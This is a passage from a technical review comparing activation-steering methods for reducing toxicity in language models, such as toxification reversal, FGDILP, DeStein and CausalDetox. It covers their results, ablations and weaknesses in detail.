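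These numbers are small, and some samples were probably left out. Three raters and 50 samples should yield 150 judgments per comparison, but the percentages fit totals of 129, 123 and 117. If so, the toxicity result against DExperts consists of 22 wins and 11 losses, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters also often disagreed, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.244, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

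### Where in the network the effect arises

Leong and colleagues switched the reversal off in some layers and measured how much of the toxicity reduction remained. They switched it off in growing blocks of layers from the bottom (the input side), in growing blocks from the top, and in a four-layer window that moved through the network. Most of the reduction came from the middle and upper layers. Skipping the layers below about the 16th barely weakened it, and applying the reversal only in those layers reduced toxicity only slightly.

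The norm factor showed a similar pattern. In the middle and upper heads, its average size across 1,000 non-toxic prompts correlated more strongly with the drop in toxicity than it did in the lower heads. But the correlations reached only about 0.25, so a head's norm factor is a poor guide to how much that head contributes. The similarity factor had a notable correlation in only a few scattered heads.

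They also followed the prompt "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to" through the layers. It contains no abusive word, but GPT-2 Large tends to continue it with violence. They picked 14 violent or abusive verbs, including "slap", "kick" and "kill", from the most probable next tokens. They then used the logit lens to see how probable these verbs were partway through the network. The logit lens compares the residual stream at an intermediate layer with the vocabulary as if that layer were the final one.

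In the unmodified model, the combined probability of the 14 verbs rose to nearly 100% at layer 24, then fell to just over 20% at the output. "Kill" accounts for most of that peak, since no other verb went much above 8% at any layer. With toxification reversal, the combined probability never reached 1% and was close to zero from around layer 16. Ten sampled continuations included "kick you" and "slap you" from the unmodified model, and "talk to you" and "hug you" from the steered model.

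The timing agrees with the layer ablation, which also suggested that the reversal begins to matter at layer 16. However, this evidence comes from a single prompt, which Leong and colleagues chose because the base model responds to it so badly. The logit lens is also imprecise in the middle of a network. At layer 24 of the unmodified model, it showed a violent continuation as almost certain, but the actual output was mostly something else.

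### Cost, coverage and replication

Toxification reversal needs two forward passes for every token, and the first handles two inputs at once. Li and colleagues timed GPT-2 Large on 100 prompts and found that the method took 73% longer than ordinary generation. Leong and colleagues reduced their own time per sample from 828 to 756 milliseconds by skipping the lowest 16 layers, which increased toxicity only slightly. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outside users cannot apply it to a model available only through an API.

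More fundamentally, the method can subtract only what the prefix evokes. If a model hasn't learned to associate some form of abuse with words such as "rude" or "racist", the toxic and polite versions will produce similar value vectors for it, and the abuse will remain. Leong and colleagues expected this to be a particular problem for small models. They also wrote the prefixes to match Perspective's definition of toxicity, and their classifier imitated Perspective's scores. The method therefore targeted the kinds of toxicity that the test measured, which may make it look more thorough than it is.

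Later measurements on the same model varied widely. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts.

| Measured by | Prompts | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues | Non-toxic | 38.2% → 17.5% | 11.3 → 13.1 | 16% |
| Leong and colleagues | Toxic | 84.2% → 62.5% | 11.9 → 13.8 | 16% |
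| Li and colleagues | Random sample | 56.7% → 23.5% | 27.3 → 40.7 | 49% |
| Ko and colleagues | Challenging | 97.6% → 88.3% | 6.9 → 45.8 | 565% |

Li and colleagues confirmed the large drop in toxicity but measured a greater loss of fluency than the original study, and the loss was greater still on models with about 7 billion parameters. Ko and colleagues found almost no benefit and a severe loss of fluency. In their tests, unlike in the original study, self-debiasing did better than this method, reaching a toxicity probability of 39.4% with a perplexity of 14.3 at $\lambda$ = 10. The original study had found that self-debiasing at that setting had hardly any effect on toxic prompts.

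Harder prompts alone can't explain this, because they should have made self-debiasing look worse too. A difference in prefixes may be part of the explanation. Leong and colleagues gave self-debiasing their own toxic prefix to make the comparison fair, but self-debiasing may work better with other prefixes. Whatever the cause, the 16% rise in perplexity comes from one experiment and shouldn't be treated as a general property of the method.

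Saglam and Kalogerias still used toxification reversal as a baseline for GPT-2 Large in 2026. They measured a toxic rate of 0.2% with it on BOLD, a set of 23,679 sentence openings. BOLD prompts rarely lead to toxic text even without detoxification. Ko and colleagues found a rate of only 3% for the unmodified Llama 2 7B on the first 1,000 prompts.

### Several toxic prefixes for each prompt

A fixed prefix describes toxicity in general, but a given prompt may elicit threats and no profanity. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced FGDILP, a method in which the model writes a separate set of prefixes for each prompt.

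The model first writes several continuations of the prompt. For each one it then answers questions such as whether the text contains a threat, and the method turns the answer into a score:

$$P(\text{threat} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

There are six such questions, covering general toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, attacks on someone's identity, profanity and insults. The highest-scoring continuation for each type becomes a toxic prefix, and the one with the lowest general toxicity becomes the polite prefix. The remaining steps follow toxification reversal, except that the six toxic versions of the prompt produce six difference vectors in each layer.

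To combine the six vectors without letting them cancel each other where they disagree, FGDILP first sets all but the largest entries of each vector to zero. Keeping the top 20% worked well for GPT-2 Large. At each position, it then adds up the positive and negative entries separately, picks the sign with the larger total, and keeps the largest entry with that sign. If three vectors have 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6 at some position, the positive total of 0.8 exceeds the negative total of 0.6, so the fused vector gets 0.5. Averaging would have given 0.07. FGDILP then subtracts the fused vector from the plain prompt's value vectors, using scaling factors adapted from those of Leong and colleagues.

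| Prompts | Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 85.8% | 12.98 | 0.82 |
| Toxic | Toxification reversal | 62.6% | 15.18 | 0.83 |
| Toxic | FGDILP | 51.9% | 22.91 | 0.74 |
| Non-toxic | Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 38.9% | 12.01 | 0.81 |
| Non-toxic | Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 14.10 | 0.82 |
| Non-toxic | FGDILP | 15.4% | 21.98 | 0.72 |

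On toxic prompts, FGDILP lowered toxicity probability by a further 11 points, but perplexity rose by half and the text became more repetitive. On non-toxic prompts, it lowered toxicity probability by only 2 points, with similar increases in perplexity and repetition. A stronger setting of toxification reversal would probably have done as well on non-toxic prompts, since Leong and colleagues had already reached 15.8% by raising $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with a perplexity of 13.74. However, Yi and colleagues reported that human raters found FGDILP's text more fluent than toxification reversal's, despite its higher perplexity.

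There is little evidence that distinguishing six types of toxicity helps FGDILP. In an ablation on toxic prompts, FGDILP reached a toxicity probability of 52.2%. When Yi and colleagues ignored the types and used the six most toxic continuations as prefixes, the probability was 52.5%, compared with 58.0% for six randomly chosen continuations. Choosing strongly toxic prefixes therefore reduced toxicity much more than sorting them by type did.

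GPT-2 Large was also poor at recognizing the types in its own text. When asked whether continuations of toxic prompts contained profanity, it was 94% accurate, but the correlation between its yes-or-no answers and the true labels was 0.01. A model that always answered "no" could be about as accurate if few of the texts contained profanity.

The fusion rule had a larger effect. Averaging the six vectors gave 55.1%, while adding them gave 24.9% but raised perplexity from 23 to 120. Yi and colleagues also tried subtracting at four positions in the feed-forward part of each layer. Toxicity probability stayed above 75% at all four, compared with 53.2% for the attention heads on the same 100 prompts, and perplexity exceeded 1,200 at one of them.

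Yi and colleagues also tested newer models on FFT, a set of provocative questions, some of them wrapped in prompts that people wrote to get around safety training. For the base model Llama 2 7B, toxicity probability fell from 71.2% without steering to 43.3% with toxification reversal and 31.0% with FGDILP. Perplexity rose from 8.3 without steering to 10.5 with toxification reversal and 25.8 with FGDILP.

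These scores are based only on the reply. An answer such as "Yes, this is common sense" looks harmless unless the reader knows the question was whether disabled people are a burden. Yi and colleagues therefore also used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that evaluates the question and reply together. With this classifier, the share of Llama 2 7B's replies rated toxic fell only from 58.4% to 53.8% with toxification reversal and to 52.9% with FGDILP.

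For the chat version of Llama 2, the two measures moved in opposite directions. FGDILP cut toxicity probability from 32.1% to 10.0%, but the share of replies that Llama Guard flagged rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.8%, and with toxification reversal it rose to 32.4%. Yi and colleagues suspected that the style of the replies was affecting Llama Guard's classifications. Steering may also have weakened the chat model's refusals. In one of their examples, the unsteered model declined to answer a question that assumed Muslims were unacceptable, while both steered versions engaged with the question, and their replies included a question about the user's experiences behind it.

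FGDILP made generation require even more computation. For each token, the model had to process seven prefixed versions of the prompt plus the plain one, and it had to write and grade the candidate prefixes beforehand. Later work mostly computed the vectors in advance. *CausalDetox* (2026) steers only selected heads and uses no prefixes. One version uses the same difference of means for every input. The other builds a vector for each input from stored differences between toxic and non-toxic examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the current text.

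## Precomputed toxicity vectors for attention heads

DeStein, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, steers the same value vectors as toxification reversal, but it computes one toxicity direction per head in advance and reuses it for every prompt and token. Generation then needs only one forward pass per token. Researchers can compute these directions from matched pairs of texts.

### How DeStein builds and applies the vectors

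Li and colleagues generate 10,000 samples of up to 100 tokens from GPT-2 Large without a prompt, score them with Perspective, and keep the 500 most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrites each one politely while keeping its meaning. Because the two texts in a pair share a topic, subtracting one from the other should cancel most of it, as with Wang and colleagues' blanked-out sentences.

GPT-4's version may also be better written than GPT-2's, and the difference would then include fluency. To limit this, Li and colleagues keep only pairs in which the two texts have similar likelihoods. They also put a toxic or polite prefix, like those of Leong and colleagues, in front of each text.

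They then pick 20 pairs at random, run them through the model and average the differences at every head:

$$d^{l,h} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\left(v_{\text{tox},i}^{l,h} - v_{\text{non},i}^{l,h}\right)$$

For GPT-2 Large, this produces 720 vectors of 64 numbers each, which take up 180 kilobytes. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order and adds the result.)

Some heads distinguish toxic from polite text much better than others. DeStein therefore trains a linear probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The probe's accuracy, $c^{l,h}$, becomes the head's weight:

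$$\tilde v^{l,h} = v^{l,h} - \alpha\, c^{l,h}\, d^{l,h}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.38, the setting for GPT-2 Large, a head whose probe is 95% accurate has a steering strength of 0.36. A head whose probe does no better than guessing still has a strength of 0.19, because guessing is right half the time. The strengths therefore differ by a factor of about two at most, and DeStein steers even heads that seem to contain no information about toxicity.

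### Results on GPT-2 Large

Li and colleagues tested DeStein on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.557 to 0.203, and toxicity probability fell from 56.7% to 6.1%. Perplexity rose from 27.3 to 37.8, but the text became no more repetitive (distinct-2 stayed at 0.86). In the same test, toxification reversal reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.360, with a slightly higher perplexity of 40.7.

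DeStein cut toxicity probability from 83.9% to 11.1% on toxic prompts and from 29.6% to 1.2% on non-toxic prompts. Perplexity rose by 39% on both, so the output lost as much fluency on non-toxic prompts as on toxic ones, although there was far less toxicity to remove. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fixed subtraction and suggest combining DeStein with a toxicity classifier.

Saglam and Kalogerias reran DeStein on the same model in their low-temperature setup. They used RealToxicityPrompts, BOLD, and AttaQ, which is a set of 1,402 prompts from research on safety vulnerabilities.

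| Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging RealToxicityPrompts | 0.591 → 0.116 | 4.13 → 8.72 | 111% |
| AttaQ | 0.179 → 0.055 | 3.36 → 5.77 | 72% |
| BOLD | 0.059 → 0.020 | 4.80 → 7.22 | 50% |

The rerun confirms the large drop in toxicity, but fluency fell more than in the original test. The low temperature may explain part of this, since the unmodified model's perplexity was very low. The BOLD result is the least favorable to DeStein, because perplexity rose by half even though only 1.4% of those prompts led to any toxic continuation without steering.

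### Larger models

Larger models rarely write toxic text without a prompt, so Li and colleagues prompted them with 1,000 toxic sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites by people. They used 40 pairs instead of 20 and a steering strength of 0.3.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.560 → 0.322 | 59.0% → 16.0% | 18.1 → 25.0 |
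| Llama 2 7B | 0.539 → 0.296 | 55.0% → 17.0% | 17.7 → 29.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.622 → 0.437 | 66.1% → 38.2% | 16.1 → 33.3 |
| MPT 7B | 0.506 → 0.291 | 50.0% → 15.7% | 14.0 → 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.543 → 0.353 | 56.0% → 19.0% | 17.0 → 20.3 |

DeStein worked on every model, but best on GPT-2 Large. Perplexity rose by 19% in Llama 2 13B but more than doubled in OPT 6.7B. OPT also remained the most toxic model, with a toxicity probability of 66% on toxic prompts after steering.

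Toxification reversal did much worse on these models. In Llama 2 7B it lowered expected maximum toxicity only to 0.413, while perplexity rose from 17.7 to 84.0. Perplexity also reached 75.0 in OPT and 84.7 in MPT. Li and colleagues conclude that the method suits small models and adapts poorly to large ones.

Li and colleagues' settings may partly explain this. Leong and colleagues used exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 for the norm and similarity factors, whereas Li and colleagues used 2 and 1.5 on the larger models. In the earlier example with one head, that change would raise the steering strength from 1.68 to about 7.3. On GPT-2 Large, Li and colleagues used 2 and 2.5, which may also help explain why they measured a 49% rise in perplexity there, while Leong and colleagues measured only 16%. Li and colleagues report that they chose the GPT-2 settings for the best results, but they don't show how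 toxification reversal performs on the larger models at lower strengths.

They also had GPT-4 and Gemini choose between continuations from the two methods on Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 chose DeStein's in 71% of cases and Gemini in 63%. These results are weak evidence because the published prompt puts DeStein's text first, and language model judges can favor the first option. GPT-4 was also used to help build DeStein's polite examples.

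Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on MMLU to see whether steering damaged its knowledge. Accuracy fell from 0.557 to 0.530. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost about 9% of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell most in the social sciences, from 0.634 to 0.598, and least in science and mathematics, from 0.443 to 0.430. Fine-tuning the same model on non-toxic text also lowered overall accuracy to 0.530. They didn't run MMLU on the other models, and perplexity rose least in Llama 2 13B, so OPT may well have lost more accuracy.

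### Which parts of DeStein matter

Li and colleagues changed one component at a time on GPT-2 Large, using 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts.

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.203 | 4% | 39.4 |
| Pairs from ParaDetox | 0.327 | 19% | 32.1 |
| Self-generated texts, not matched in pairs | 0.216 | 7% | 41.6 |
| Same weight for every head | 0.207 | 4% | 39.4 |
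| Steering feed-forward outputs instead of heads | 0.404 | 26% | 148.1 |
| Steering both | 0.249 | 6% | 59.8 |

With 100 prompts, one percentage point of toxicity probability is a single prompt, so small differences mean little. The results for different numbers of pairs give an idea of the noise. With 10, 20, 40 and 60 pairs, expected maximum toxicity was 0.209, 0.203, 0.229 and 0.213, and perplexity was 51.9, 39.4, 43.1 and 43.4, with no clear trend in either. Matching the texts in pairs changed toxicity by 0.013, well within the 0.026 range of those toxicity results.

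Using the model's own text made the biggest difference among the choices of data, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the table. The ParaDetox version has higher toxicity and lower perplexity, which is what weaker steering would produce. In a separate test, Li and colleagues ran the normal method at a strength of 0.3 and measured a perplexity of 32.1, the same as for the ParaDetox version, and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.270. At equal perplexity, the advantage of self-generated pairs in expected maximum toxicity shrinks from 0.124 to 0.057.

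The head weights made almost no difference (0.207 without them, 0.203 with them), which isn't surprising given their narrow range. In a harsher test, steering only the half of the heads with the most accurate probes gave an expected maximum toxicity of 0.262 and a perplexity of 33.2, while steering only the other half gave 0.315 and 31.0. Judging by the tests at different strengths, steering all the heads more weakly would give similar toxicity at the same perplexities, so probe accuracy seems to be a poor guide to which heads are worth steering.

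Steering the feed-forward outputs was worse on both measures, so adjusting the strength is unlikely to rescue it.

### Selecting heads by estimated causal effect

If probe accuracy is a poor guide, ranking heads by another criterion might identify ones that matter more. *CausalDetox*, which four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign released in April 2026, uses an estimated probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature that is either on or off, PNS is the probability that the text would be toxic with the feature on and harmless with it off.

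Suppose that, out of 100 texts, 30 would be toxic only with the feature on, 10 would be toxic either way and 60 would be harmless either way. PNS is then 0.30. A feature can predict toxicity well and still have a PNS of zero, for example if political topics make both the feature and insults more common but the feature has no effect on the insults.

Nobody can observe the same text with the feature both on and off, so the Illinois researchers estimate a lower bound on the logarithm of PNS from recorded activations. They run toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and record every head's output. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduces the combined outputs for each text to 32 numbers. These are meant to capture what the heads have in common, such as topic and style. For each head, a linear regression then predicts the toxicity label from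 that head's output $v_i$ and the 32 shared numbers $c_i$. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\left(u_i^2 + 2u_i g_i\right), \qquad u_i = \beta\cdot(v_i - \bar v), \qquad g_i = \gamma\cdot(c_i - \bar c)$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the regression coefficients, bars mark averages and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error. The term $u_i$ is the head's contribution to the prediction for text $i$, and $g_i$ is the contribution of the shared features.

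The expression in brackets equals $(u_i + g_i)^2 - g_i^2$. The score therefore measures how much more the predictions vary when the head's contribution is added to that of the shared features. It is based on correlations, because calculating it doesn't involve disabling any heads. It reflects cause and effect only if the 32 numbers capture everything that influences both the head and the label. *CausalDetox* doesn't claim to have fully identified causal effects, and relies on a separate test, described below, in which the researchers disable heads.

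The models have about 1,000 heads each. The main experiments steer the top 36 in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, 18 in Vicuna 7B and only 5 in Mistral 7B, using

$$\tilde v^{l,h} = v^{l,h} - \alpha\, s^{l,h}\, d^{l,h}$$

where $d^{l,h}$ is the difference of means and $s^{l,h}$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. This rule comes from inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for making models more truthful, which selects the heads with the most accurate probes. The Illinois researchers use that selection as their baseline.

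### A separate vector for each input

A single average may fit some kinds of toxicity badly, so *CausalDetox* also has a version that adapts the vector to the input. It searches the stored toxic and polite pairs for the $k$ examples whose activations most resemble those of the prompt, and averages their differences:

$$d_{\text{local}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\left(v_{\text{tox},j} - v_{\text{non},j}\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\tau s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\tau s_m}}$$

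Here $s_j$ is the cosine similarity between the prompt and example $j$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the average favors the closest examples. If $\tau$ = 10, an example with a similarity of 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with 0.7. The method then mixes this local average with the ordinary global average, usually 75% to 25%, to make the result less erratic.

In Llama 3 8B, with 36 heads and 256 neighbors, the local vector lowered the average toxicity score on ToxiGen to 0.173, compared with 0.183 for the global vector and 0.250 without steering. Perplexity was 14.8 with the local vector and 13.0 with the global one. With only 64 neighbors, the local vector's toxicity score was 0.236, worse than the global vector's.

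The small improvement from 0.183 to 0.173 may be noise, since an equal mix of local and global vectors scored 0.211, worse than the settings on either side of it. The case for local vectors is also weakened by how well global vectors transfer. Those fitted on ToxiGen worked about as well on two other datasets as vectors fitted on those datasets. With the ToxiGen vectors, toxicity was 0.216 on Implicit Hate and 0.363 on ParaDetox, compared with 0.214 and 0.364 for the vectors fitted on each dataset.

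### Results on three datasets

ParaDetox pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites, but ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, a collection of indirect hate speech, have no such pairs. The Illinois researchers built PARATOX by prompting Vicuna 13B to write a toxic and a polite paraphrase of each sentence in those two datasets. They chose Vicuna because the Llama models they tried often refused to write the toxic versions. Vicuna produced a usable toxic paraphrase for 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences and 99.6% of the Implicit Hate sentences. Since one model wrote both halves of every pair, the vectors may partly capture how Vicuna writes toxic text.

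Each cell below gives the average toxicity score without steering, with steering on heads chosen by probe accuracy, and with steering on heads chosen by PNS. The scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier.

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.250 / 0.208 / 0.183 | 0.299 / 0.236 / 0.214 | 0.475 / 0.379 / 0.364 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.178 / 0.164 / 0.139 | 0.228 / 0.195 / 0.155 | 0.387 / 0.358 / 0.348 |
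| Mistral 7B | 0.159 / 0.133 / 0.121 | 0.236 / 0.217 / 0.194 | 0.310 / 0.283 / 0.248 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.256 / 0.173 / 0.152 | 0.283 / 0.167 / 0.145 | 0.456 / 0.435 / 0.381 |

The gain over probe-based selection is small, averaging 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranging from 0.011 to 0.053. The "5.34%" in the abstract of *CausalDetox* is the largest of these gains, 0.0534 points. In half of the twelve comparisons, the gain is no larger than the reported spread for at least one of the two scores. The advantage is probably still real, because PNS selection did better in all twelve. Averaged over the table, probe selection cut toxicity by about 16% and PNS selection by about 25%.

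PNS selection raised perplexity by at most 16%, and in eight of the twelve comparisons it reduced fluency less than probe selection did. The largest difference was in Llama 3 8B on ToxiGen, where perplexity stayed at 13.0 with PNS-selected heads and rose to 19.4 with probe-selected ones.

Reasoning declined more noticeably, even though the reduction in toxicity was fairly modest. At the main settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 3.5 to 5.5 points. It dropped from 51.4% to 46.7% in Llama 3 8B, from 75.0% to 71.5% in Qwen, from 64.3% to 59.7% in Mistral and from 46.0% to 40.5% in Vicuna.

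A small human evaluation produced the same ranking. Two raters, both authors of the paper, judged outputs from Llama 3 8B on 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 24.0% of outputs toxic without steering, 20.3% with probe selection and 18.4% with PNS selection. The difference between the two selection methods is about two of the 120 ratings for each.

### Controls for head selection and retrieval

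The researchers kept the retrieval the same and varied only the heads, to separate the effect of head choice from that of the local vectors. On ToxiGen, steering 36 random heads in Llama 3 8B lowered the toxicity score only from 0.250 to 0.245. Probe-selected heads lowered it to 0.204 and PNS-selected heads to 0.173. Choosing heads carefully therefore matters when a method steers so few of them, whereas DeStein, which steers all of them, gained almost nothing from its weights.

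In another control, the researchers tested whether it matters that each toxic example has its own polite counterpart. They randomly reassigned the polite examples among the retrieved pairs and averaged the differences again. Toxicity returned to 0.248, almost the unsteered level, so they concluded that the matching was essential.

This result is puzzling, because reassigning partners doesn't change a plain average of differences. If two toxic examples have activations of 5 and 7 and their polite counterparts 1 and 4, the differences are 4 and 3, with an average of 3.5. After swapping the polite examples, the differences are 1 and 6, and the average is still 3.5. Weighting by similarity would change the outcome somewhat, but the published formula for this control has no weights. Either the experiment differed from the formula or something else caused the change. Until that is clear, the control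 provides little evidence about matching.

The best evidence for PNS comes from disabling heads without steering. The researchers removed the output of the highest-ranked heads in Llama 3 8B, once with heads ranked by PNS and once with heads ranked by probe accuracy.

| Heads removed | Toxicity, ranked by PNS | Perplexity | Toxicity, ranked by probe | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
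| 6 | 0.233 | 12.9 | 0.244 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.258 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 15.4 | 0.237 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.1 | 0.239 | 30.5 |

Removing heads in PNS order lowered toxicity steadily, while removing them in probe order had an erratic effect and damaged fluency more. The PNS ranking seems to find heads that contribute more to toxic output. But removing all 36 heads left 84% of the original toxicity score, so they are not necessary for toxic text in the everyday sense. Other heads also contribute. On Implicit Hate, steering 72 heads in Llama 3 8B instead of 18 lowered toxicity from 0.263 to 0.145, but raised perplexity from 13.3 to 17.2.

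### Whether a few heads are enough in larger models

*Head Pursuit* (2025) supports the idea that a small number of heads can affect toxicity. It uses toxic words from Mistral's own responses to identify heads, then reverses the sign of their outputs. Reversing 8, 16 or 32 of these heads noticeably reduced the number of toxic responses on RealToxicityPrompts and a second dataset. Toxic words not used to select the heads also became rarer. Reversing random heads had no such benefit and sometimes increased toxicity.

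The evidence for larger models is weaker. *CausalDetox* tests the method on Vicuna 13B, where the best of four settings lowered toxicity only from 0.213 to 0.204 and the strongest raised it to 0.215. The paper presents this as confirmation that the method generalizes to larger models, but it had almost no effect on this one.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports a similar problem in a 70-billion-parameter model. It scores each head by counting how many of the 50 tokens that the head's output most strongly suggests are on a list of toxic words. The five highest-scoring heads accounted for only about 10% of the toxic signal, and disabling the flagged heads worked no better than disabling random ones. If toxicity is spread this thinly in large models generally, methods that steer only a few heads can act on only a small part of it.

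## Subtracting toxicity vectors from the residual stream

If many attention heads each contribute a little to toxic text, steering the residual stream may be easier than steering each head separately. All the heads write to that stream, so subtracting one vector from it can counteract them all at once. The vector can come from a linear probe, the model's own weights or a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

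### Toxicity vectors in the feed-forward weights

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) first trained a linear probe to recognize toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. They used 561,808 labelled comments from Jigsaw and averaged the last-layer activations over each comment's tokens. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

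They then looked for weights in the model that write in the probe's direction. The feed-forward part of each layer expands the residual stream to 4,096 numbers, and each of these numbers multiplies a fixed vector stored in the weights. The output is the sum:

$$m^{l} = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} c_i^{l} f_i^{l}, \qquad c_i^{l} = g(x \cdot k_i^{l})$$

Here $f_i^{l}$ is the stored feed-forward vector, $k_i^{l}$ is a second stored vector that determines which inputs activate it, $x$ is the residual stream and $g$ is the nonlinear function. The input changes only the coefficient $c_i^{l}$, never the vector itself. (The literature calls these feed-forward vectors "value vectors" too, but they are unrelated to the value vectors of attention heads.)

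GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 feed-forward vectors. Lee and colleagues kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity to the probe. To find which words each vector promotes, they multiplied it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) introduced this technique in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, where they also cut GPT-2's toxicity by almost half by boosting ten feed-forward vectors.

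The vectors closest to the probe have different themes. One in layer 19 mostly promotes swearwords, one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Most feed-forward vectors are harder to interpret. When Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to find patterns in the top words of randomly chosen GPT-2 vectors, about 37% of the words fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for vectors of random numbers.

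Lee and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the 128 vectors share. The strongest promotes insults and swearwords. The third promotes words for women's bodies and "girlfriends". The researchers attribute this to the dataset and the model. Subtracting the third direction would make many inoffensive sentences about women less likely.

The researchers tested each vector by subtracting it from the last-layer residual stream during generation. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They scaled each subtracted vector so that perplexity roughly matched the DPO model's, which makes the toxicity scores directly comparable.

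The table gives the average Perspective score on the 1,199 challenging prompts and the perplexity on Wikipedia text. F1 measures how much the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real continuations. It is the harmonic mean of the share of generated tokens that appear in the real continuation and the share of tokens in the real continuation that appear in the generated one.

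| Model | Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Subtract the probe vector | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.193 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Subtract one layer-19 feed-forward vector | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.192 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Subtract the strongest shared direction | 0.268 | 23.5 | 0.193 |
| GPT-2 Medium | DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.195 |
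| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.359 | 6.10 | 0.227 |
| Llama 2 7B | Subtract the probe vector | 0.256 | 6.52 | 0.225 |
| Llama 2 7B | Subtract one layer-19 feed-forward vector | 0.171 | 6.52 | 0.225 |
| Llama 2 7B | Subtract the strongest shared direction | 0.246 | 6.50 | 0.225 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 0.138 | 6.59 | 0.194 |

In GPT-2 Medium, subtracting the probe vector lowered toxicity by 46%, and DPO lowered it by 54%. In Llama 2, subtracting a single feed-forward vector lowered toxicity by 52%, compared with 29% for the probe vector, so the direction that best detects toxicity is not always the best one to subtract. DPO lowered toxicity the most in both models, but in Llama 2 it also reduced F1 by 15%, while subtracting vectors hardly changed F1.

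In one sample, unsteered GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with an expletive. After the researchers subtracted the layer-19 vector, the model continued with "work. I've been working on this for a while", though the expletive was still the second most likely next word. For the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the expletive went from the most likely next word to the fourth most likely.

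DPO left the feed-forward vectors almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues concluded that the tuned GPT-2 avoids activating the toxic ones, but *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues) later attributed only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect to toxic neurons.

### Why the subtraction works like a soft blocklist

A vector subtracted at the very end of the forward pass has a simple effect. Let $x$ be the final vector for the current token, $w$ the toxicity direction and $U$ the output matrix, which has one row $u_k$ for each token in the vocabulary. Matrix multiplication is linear, so

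$$U(x - \alpha w) = Ux - \alpha\, Uw$$

The first term, $Ux$, contains the original logits. The second contains one number per vocabulary token and does not depend on the prompt. The logit of token $k$ always falls by $\alpha\, u_k \cdot w$, and its new probability is

$$p'_k \propto p_k\, e^{-\alpha\, u_k \cdot w}$$

Suppose $u_k \cdot w$ is 0.1 for "smart" and 0.4 for "stupid", and the steering strength is 5. Starting from the logits in the earlier example, the subtraction lowers "smart" from 2 to 1.5 and "stupid" from 1 to −1. "Smart" is then about 12 times as probable as "stupid", up from 2.7 times.

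This is a softer version of the word ban that Gehman and colleagues tried. Every word in the vocabulary gets its own penalty, including words that nobody would think to put on a list. Words with a negative score become more likely.

But "stupid" gets the same penalty in "you are stupid" as in "there are no stupid questions". As with a word ban, a threat made of ordinary words may get through. The model can also still produce a word it was almost certain to use. A penalty of 2 logits lowers a probability of 50% to 12%, but a probability of 99% only to 93%, assuming the other words keep their logits.

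The equation is exact only if the subtraction happens immediately before the output matrix. GPT-2 first normalizes the final residual stream: it subtracts the average of the 1,024 entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$ and multiplies by learned weights $q$. If the subtraction comes before this step, the new logits are

$$z' = \frac{s}{s'}\, z - \frac{\alpha}{s'}\, U(q \odot \bar w)$$

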